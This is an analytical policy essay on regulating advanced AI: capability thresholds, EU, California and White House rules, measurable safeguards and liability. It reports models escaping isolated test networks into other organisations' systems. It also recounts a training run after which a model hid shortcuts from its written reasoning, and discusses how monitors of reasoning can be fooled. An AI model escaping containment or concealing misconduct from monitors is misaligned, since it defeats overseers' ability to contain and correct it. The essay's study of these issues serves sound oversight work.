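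Models' capabilities have become harder to measure as they improve. According to a progress report by METR (2026), the original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, and by February 2026 models could do almost all of even an expanded set. When a model passes nearly every test, the results are little guide to how much more it could do. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) discusses a model with an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours and a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

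Suppose a company had set a capability threshold at 40 hours. If the existing model's true figure was 12 hours, new models would cross the threshold in about six months at the current pace. If it was 5.3 hours, they would take more than ten months. If it was 66 hours, the existing model had already crossed the threshold, and a company that relied on the central estimate of 12 could release it without the required safeguards.

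New tasks can narrow the range, but they are slow to prepare. Having two people attempt each of 50 tasks that last 32 hours takes 3,200 hours of skilled work. Some abilities also can't be scored against an answer key. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but the newest models came much closer to the required standard than those of a year earlier. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

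ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The evidence that capabilities are growing quickly is therefore stronger than the evidence for any model's exact time horizon, which a threshold depends on. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

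Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks such measurements greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. He estimated METR-style time horizons from models' general benchmark scores, then compared them with data from inside two AI companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, his estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The gap is a reason to doubt forecasts of what AI will do in offices and laboratories. It is less reassuring about misuse, because an attacker can choose tasks that suit the model and does not need it to succeed most of the time.

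### How imperfect thresholds can discipline decisions

Even an uncertain threshold can change what a company does. CSET argues that criteria defined in advance prevent companies from adjusting their tolerance for risk just before a release. Managers might see a worrying test result while customers are waiting and a rival is about to release its own model. If the result crosses a threshold they have already set, they have to add safeguards, withhold the model, or explain why they abandoned their own rule.

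EPA's cancer estimates were rough, but it still used a risk threshold of 1 in 10,000 to decide when it would normally require further cuts in pollution. Because EPA published its two-point benchmark for IQ loss from lead, critics could argue about whether two points was too many. Outsiders can debate a published AI threshold in the same way, provided that the company defines it clearly enough for them to tell when a model has crossed it.

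A risk threshold constrains a company less if the company can rewrite it whenever it becomes inconvenient. Under the EU's Code, a company that changes its framework must record what it changed and why, and give the AI Office the complete new framework within five business days of confirming it. The public may see only a summary.

Outside assessors also depend on what companies allow them to reveal. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but, to avoid helping competitors, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers therefore cannot check most of METR's reasoning.

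The AI Office is entitled to more information than the public, but it needs staff who can assess it. When the Commission published the Code, the experts who had drafted the safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff and to change recruitment rules so that the office could compete for specialists with the companies it oversees.

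## Requiring state-of-the-art safeguards for advanced AI

A regulator that cannot estimate how much harm an AI model will do can still require its developer to use safeguards as good as the best in the industry. Three measures come close to requiring this: the "state of the art" requirements in EU law, a California law on safety frameworks, and an accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026. Unlike EPA's discharge limits for paper mills, none of them specifies how well a safeguard must perform.

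### What the existing duties require

The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice require providers of the most advanced models to meet the state of the art, which the Code defines as the "forefront of relevant research, governance and technology". The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026), a summary of a memo the policy group wrote with Oxford researchers, reports that the Code expressly applies this standard to model evaluations and risk modelling. Evaluations test what a model can do, and risk modelling works out how its abilities could lead to harm. The Code therefore requires the best methods for assessing danger more clearly than it requires the best methods for reducing it.

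The Act is binding. A company may decline to sign the Code, but it must then show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

California's SB 53, which became law on 29 September 2025, is also binding. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk (text archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or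 evading control.

The framework must describe how the developer sets capability thresholds, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased models from theft. It must also describe the developer's approach to incorporating recognised standards and agreed industry best practices. An analysis for the California Assembly notes that the bill prescribes no particular standards. The developer decides what to promise, and the state can penalise it for breaking that promise. Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025) gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million. A developer that promises little runs less risk of a penalty than one that promises a lot, although customers and journalists can compare the frameworks.

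The White House accord is voluntary. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed it after several of them disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection that each company should have: internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor, and an independent board committee that oversees the rest. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

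The accord had no deadlines until 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies have since accepted. By 31 December, each must form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each must have minimum standards for those controls and will aim to hold the board committee's first meeting to review compliance. The companies must therefore hire auditors a month before the standards are due, and there is no deadline for completing the audits. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as calling these "minimum internal standards". That suggests each company will write its own, although the six also agreed to meet regularly to develop common ones.

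| Rule | Binding? | Who decides what is good enough |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | The AI Office, with the Code as a guide |
| EU Code of Practice | No, but signing it is one way to comply with the Act | The company first, then the AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | The developer, which must then follow its own framework |
| White House accord | No | The companies, with auditors and board committees to check them |

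### Who decides what the state of the art is

For factories, an EU bureau gathers emissions data and proposes which techniques are best. The AI Act and the Code do not settle who should do this for AI, or how. The Future Society argues that acceptance by companies is not enough to make a method state of the art, and that outside experts must also find the evidence convincing, for example because another team has reproduced the result. Anyone may propose a method, including a university or a campaign group.

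The memo proposes three tests for a safeguard. The first is availability, which means that companies can adopt it. If publishing the details would help attackers, a developer may disclose only part of them. The second is proportionality, which means that the safeguard offers the best trade-off between effectiveness and burden. Where the risk is high or uncertain, regulators may demand more, even if it is more burdensome. The third is verifiability, which means that independent experts can check the developer's claims. This requires clear documentation and, for experiments, reproducible results.

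This duty is weaker than the German nuclear clause because of the availability test. Under the German clause, the authority had to refuse a licence if engineers could not provide a necessary precaution. An AI company whose safeguards are as good as anyone's could meet the state of the art even if nobody's safeguards are adequate. The Code's separate requirement to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable would have to address that case.

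A hypothetical comparison of three filters that screen requests to a model shows how far a regulator can apply the proportionality test without knowing about harm.

| Filter | Dangerous requests blocked | Harmless requests wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 2% |
| B | 95% | 2% |
| C | 99% | 10% |

The regulator can reject A immediately, because B blocks more dangerous requests and refuses no more harmless ones. Choosing between B and C requires knowing how much harm the dangerous requests could do, which a survey of filters does not measure. Suppose that users send a million harmless requests for every 1,000 dangerous ones. C then stops 40 more dangerous requests than B does, but refuses 80,000 more harmless ones. That is a poor trade-off if the 40 requests are for help writing insulting emails, and perhaps a good one if they are for help making a biological weapon.

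The Future Society wants the AI Office to look for gaps in existing safeguards, collect evidence about new ones, and announce which have become state of the art. An independent scientific panel would advise on disputed claims. The office would keep a register of current measures and restrict access to sensitive details. A company could then look up what the law requires of it, as a factory owner can consult an EU reference document. But the latest of those documents, on ceramics, took its working group five years, and the AI Office would have to update its register much faster.

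### Reasonableness as a stopping point

A company required to use good safeguards also needs to know when it may stop adding more. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, examine this problem in the European Commission's 2021 draft of the Act. The provision they criticise applied to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in education, hiring and policing, and not to the general-purpose models covered by the Code. It required developers to reduce risks "as far as possible", taking into account the state of the art, and did not mention cost.

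The Commission had taken the phrase from EU medical device law, which defines it so that a manufacturer need not reduce a risk if doing so would worsen the balance between the device's benefits and risks. The draft AI Act left out this definition.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino describe what happened when the Commission strictly interpreted the duty to reduce the risks of medical devices as far as possible. In 2010 it objected to an international standard that let manufacturers consider cost. The standards body then clarified that European law did not allow economic considerations. The organisations that certify devices complained that they no longer knew when manufacturers could stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised clients to record any economic analysis in a separate document. Certifiers came to accept state-of-the-art measures as evidence that a manufacturer had met the duty. In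 practice, the absolute duty became a technology-based standard, and manufacturers had a reason to hide how they had weighed cost.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino prefer the European Parliament's amendments, which limited the duty to what is reasonable. They draw on negligence law, in which a court asks whether a careful person would have taken a precaution, given its burden and the harm it might prevent. They also want regulators and the people affected to help decide how much risk is tolerable, because that decision can't be made on technical grounds alone.

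Suppose that another round of safety testing would cost €1 million and prevent an expected €400,000 of harm. A developer that must reduce risk as far as possible has to do the testing. A developer that must only balance costs and benefits can skip it. If the regulator counts harm three times as heavily as cost, because it wants to err towards safety, the benefit becomes:

3 × €400,000 = €1.2 million

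The developer must then do the testing. A reasonableness standard gives a clearer stopping point than "as far as possible", but it depends on the €400,000 figure, which nobody can estimate confidently for a novel hazard. Its more modest advantage in such a case is that the developer has to write down its guess about the danger, so others can challenge it.

### A federal floor that cannot fall

In August 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposed a much stronger system. ARI argues that state laws such as SB 53 do not ensure that a company's framework is good enough. Its proposal, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, would have a federal regulator set minimum standards for every framework and revise them on a fixed cycle. The plan would cover developers that have begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training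 in the past year.

Each framework would have to address five dangers: weapons of mass destruction and explosives, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, models that act outside human control, and the automation of AI research. For each danger, the developer would explain its tests, state which results would trigger a response, and say when it would notify the government. The regulator could add dangers to the list but not remove any.

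ARI treats feasibility differently from the courts that reviewed OSHA's standards. Proven methods would inform the minimum, but the regulator could set it above what companies had already demonstrated. If one developer demonstrated a stronger safeguard, the regulator could require it of everyone in the next cycle. ARI explicitly rejects basing the minimum on average industry practice.

The minimum level of safety could never fall. A regulator might relax a technical rule if safety research advanced, but could not reduce the public's margin of safety. Suppose the standard requires filters to stop 99 per cent of a set of test attacks. Researchers then discover a new kind of attack, and the best available filter stops only 95 per cent. A standard tied to the best available technology would drop to 95 per cent. Under ARI's rule, companies would have to add another safeguard or withhold the model,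 so the standard would work more like a health-based one.

The regulator would also need to know something about harm before relaxing any rule. If a developer proposed replacing two filters with one better-behaved model, the regulator would have to judge whether the overall margin of safety stayed the same. It could compare how often each arrangement failed a common test, but only if their failures were about equally serious.

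If a danger arose between revisions, senior officials could order a company to stop developing or using a model. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. ARI presents this as an improvement on current practice because, it says, the Trump administration already regularly prevents releases using unspecified criteria. If so, companies face more government control than the voluntary accord suggests, and they cannot look up the standard they have to meet.

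### Which safeguards an inspector can measure

An inspector can measure how much gas a scrubber removes without knowing whether the gas is poisonous. A technology-based standard for AI likewise needs safeguards whose performance others can measure before anyone agrees on the danger.

Among safeguards for advanced AI, isolation comes closest to a technology-based standard. Developers sometimes test a model's hacking ability on computers that should have no connection to the outside world. Anthropic reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from such a test and got into other organisations' systems. An inspector could check the isolation by trying to send data out of the test network, without estimating what an escaped model would do. Similarly, the containment rules for gene splicing required laboratories to install air locks even though no one had established that the organisms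 were dangerous.

Removing dangerous material from a model's training data also has a measurable effect. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks before training Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) reports that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 per cent to 81 per cent. The model's predecessor had scored 33 per cent.

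Filtering reduced the score modestly. The unfiltered score was 57.5 points above the predecessor's, and filtering removed 9.5 of those points, or about a sixth of the increase. The same result can be described as a cut of about a tenth in the model's successes or as a doubling of its failures, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. The test does not show which description best predicts the effect on real attacks. The filter may have stopped the most dangerous uses if the model lost only the ability to do the hardest tasks, but attackers would hardly notice the loss of a few easy ones. Moonshot also published the finished model for anyone to download, so a capable user could try to teach it what the company had removed.

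Google found a more serious problem with measurement. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to look for misconduct. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run that accidentally penalised a model for taking shortcuts in this written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

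An inspector who counted only the shortcuts in the written reasoning would have recorded a large improvement, but the penalty had changed the evidence as well as the behaviour. Google caught this because it had another way to detect shortcuts, and it cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Moonshot's result is easier to trust because a hacking test checks whether the model completed a task rather than relying on its account of what it did. But a developer could filter out material that closely resembles the test, and the score would then fall further than the model's general hacking ability.

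| Safeguard | What an inspector could measure | What the figure may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated test computers | Whether data can leave the network | Routes the inspector did not try |
| Filters on requests and answers | Share of test attacks blocked, and of harmless requests refused | New attacks that people invent to beat the filter |
| Removal of training data | Test scores with and without the material | Users who restore the ability, and tasks outside the test |
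| Monitoring of written reasoning | Share of deliberately planted misconduct that the monitor catches | Misconduct that the model does not write down |
| Protection against theft | Whether hired attackers can steal the model | Thieves with more time or money |

A standard could reasonably start with isolation and protection against theft, because other industries already use similar controls and outside specialists can test them. Filters and data removal are suitable if the regulator keeps changing the tests. A numerical limit on misconduct in written reasoning would be a mistake on present evidence, since a developer could meet it by training the model to hide its misconduct.

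### The best five of six companies

Suppose that Congress applied the best-performer rule for toxic air pollution to the six companies in the accord. Because the rule averages the best five in so small an industry, only the worst company would drop out of the calculation. Imagine that an independent tester attacks each company's safeguards in the same way and that 1, 2, 4, 6, 12 and 20 per cent of the attacks succeed. The limit would be:

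(1 + 2 + 4 + 6 + 12) ÷ 5 = 5 per cent

Three of the six companies already meet this limit, and the others would have to improve. The best company lets through a fifth as many attacks as the rule permits. If the regulator put Nvidia in a separate category because it mainly makes chips, the other five would only have to match their own average.

With so few companies, each one can noticeably affect its own limit. If the company at 12 per cent improved to 7 before the regulator collected its data, the limit would fall from 5 to 4, and that company would still have to improve further. A company that expects such a rule has some reason to delay improvements or conceal them. This incentive is weaker in large industries, where a single plant hardly affects the average.

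The stricter rule for new plants, which must match the best existing plant, might suit AI better. If the regulator counted every new model as a new plant, each could let through no more than 1 per cent of attacks. The rule spreads slowly through industries whose factories last for decades, but AI companies replace their models within months, so it would soon cover most of the models in use. However, the best company might have reached 1 per cent because it serves a narrower range of customers, and the regulator would need to know whether this was so before treating that figure as achievable.

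The calculation also assumes that all six companies take the same test. If each company chooses its own test, as the accord and SB 53 allow, a company may score 1 per cent only because it picked easy attacks.

### Eight years is too long

EPA has to review controls on toxic air pollution every eight years, while METR's measure of AI capability has been doubling about every 3.6 months. If that rate continued, the measure would grow between reviews as follows:

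| Time between reviews | Where the interval comes from | Growth in METR's measure |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Company reports on automated research under ARI's plan | 1.8 times |
| 1 year | Review of safety frameworks under SB 53 | 10 times |
| 4 years | EU limit on gathering information for an industrial reference document | 10,000 times |
| 8 years | EPA's technology reviews | More than 100 million times |

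The last two figures extrapolate a trend that may not last that long, but they show that a safeguard chosen at the start of an eight-year cycle would have to work on models its designers could not have tested. Even a yearly review may come too late for a filter that relies on recognising known attacks.

Some requirements go out of date more slowly. A rule that test computers must have no outside connection could stay useful for years, although a more capable model might escape in a way inspectors had not considered. A rule that refers to the state of the art can also stay current without formal amendment, but a company cannot comply with an update that the AI Office has not yet announced.

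### Lock-in, capture and premature rules

Pollution laws usually specify a result to avoid locking in one method, but for AI, the test of that result can cause the same problem. If a regulator had required developers to reduce the shortcuts visible in written reasoning, Google's accidental penalty would have helped the company comply while making its model harder to monitor. People noticed at once when sterilisation plants using pollution controls exploded, but a developer that reads only the written reasoning might never learn that its model had begun to hide its shortcuts.

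Industry capture is a particular danger when the six companies that hold most of the knowledge also meet to write the standards. The Future Society would reduce the danger by admitting evidence from outside experts. ARI would let developers advise on standards but leave the decision to government. Once private auditors were available, developers would pay them through a fund run by the regulator. ARI would also limit how much of an auditor's revenue could come from one developer, rotate the examiners and restrict them from taking jobs at the companies they examine.

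Under ARI's plan, government staff would do all the examinations at first, because ARI found in August that there was no healthy market in independent AI auditors. The accord's signatories have agreed to hire auditors from that market by the end of December. Those auditors may be competent, but each company will choose its own auditor and may be one of that auditor's few large customers.

Capture can also produce rules that are too strict, if established companies favour expensive requirements that smaller rivals cannot meet. ARI's spending threshold and SB 53's revenue threshold reduce this risk by exempting smaller developers from the main duties, but they may also exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

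The remaining objection is that regulators do not yet understand AI well enough to write good rules. Supporters of early action can point to gene splicing, where NIH imposed strict containment first and relaxed it within a few years as scientists gained experience. That reply works only if the regulator can revise its rules. ARI's floor would make a mistaken requirement harder to remove, because officials would first have to show that the public's margin of safety would not shrink. But EPA's reversals since 2025 show how quickly a new administration can try to weaken rules that it merely dislikes. To keep mistakes from becoming permanent, ARI would let the whole system expire after nine years unless Congress renews it. At the current pace of AI development, nine years is a very long time to live with an error, so the case for a permanent floor is much stronger for simple protections, such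 as isolation, than for methods that researchers are still testing.

### Making companies produce the missing knowledge

A regulator that knows too little to write either kind of standard can make companies investigate the hazard themselves. Under management-based regulation, a company must identify its own dangers, choose controls, write a plan, follow it and keep records of the results. The regulator checks the plan and records. American rules on food processing and chemical plant accidents work this way.

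SB 53 is largely a law of this kind. Besides publishing its framework, a large developer must report on its risk assessments and their results whenever it releases a new or substantially changed model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. All developers of frontier models must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. These duties give officials information they could not gather by visiting a plant, because much of the relevant activity happens on a company's computers before any customer sees the model.

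Much of the information about safeguards will not be public. Developers may remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, and the state's annual incident reports, which begin in 2027, will combine and anonymise the cases. Outsiders will therefore struggle to tell which company's safeguards work best.

Management-based rules can also reward good paperwork, since a company may perfectly follow a poor plan. ARI separates two questions an auditor might answer: whether the company follows its framework, and whether the framework is adequate. SB 53's penalty for breaking a framework concerns only the first. The accord calls for auditors to assess whether a company's controls work, which is closer to the second question, but it sets no common standard for judging this.

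ARI would make the information more comparable by having every developer report the same measures of how far it has automated its own research. One measure is the share of autonomous work that a person checks. Suppose a company's AI systems make 1,000 changes a week to its software and its staff check 100 of them, or 10 per cent. If the systems later make 10,000 changes a week and the staff still check 100, the share falls to 1 per cent. The regulator would see that human oversight had weakened, even though the company had as many reviewers as before, without needing to know whether any unchecked change was harmful.

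Figures like these could eventually support a technology-based standard. Once companies report results from the same tests in the same format, a regulator can find the best performers and ask why the others do worse. Similarly, the national inventory of toxic releases came before the 1990 law on toxic air pollutants. Management-based regulation is most useful when the regulator has the staff to read what companies send and the power to set requirements based on it.

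### Leaving harms to the courts

People who favour restraint would let companies choose their own safeguards and make them pay damages if someone is harmed. Courts deal with harms that have already happened, so nobody has to predict which possible disasters need a rule. Companies know their models better than officials do, and liability gives them a reason to look for dangers that no regulator has thought of. They can also adopt a better safeguard as soon as they find one. These advantages are greatest for harms that are fairly common, limited in size and easy to trace, such as losses from a product that gives customers bad financial advice.

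The approach is much weaker for catastrophes, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose that a company worth $10 billion plans to release a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is:

$100 billion ÷ 1,000 = $100 million

But the company can lose at most $10 billion, so its expected loss is only $10 million. If it considers only damages, it will not spend $20 million on a safeguard that would eliminate the danger. Compulsory insurance could make up part of the difference, but an insurer would need to estimate the same unfamiliar risk to set a price.

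Victims would also have to prove what caused the harm. An attacker might have used several models, a textbook and help from friends. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk already excludes information that people could readily find elsewhere and some harm to which a model did not materially contribute. A court would have to settle these questions in each case, much as water officials before 1972 had to work out which factory had polluted a river. For a disease or weapon that takes years to develop, the evidence might be gone before anyone sued.

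Safeguards standards can work alongside liability in the courts. Judges who apply negligence law need to know what a careful developer would have done, and published frameworks, audit reports and a register of state-of-the-art measures would help them find out. Under ARI's plan, meeting the federal minimum would not give developers immunity from state liability law or a presumption in their favour. A company that met the minimum but ignored a cheap additional safeguard could still have to pay for the resulting harm, so it would have a reason to go beyond the standard before the regulator next revised it.
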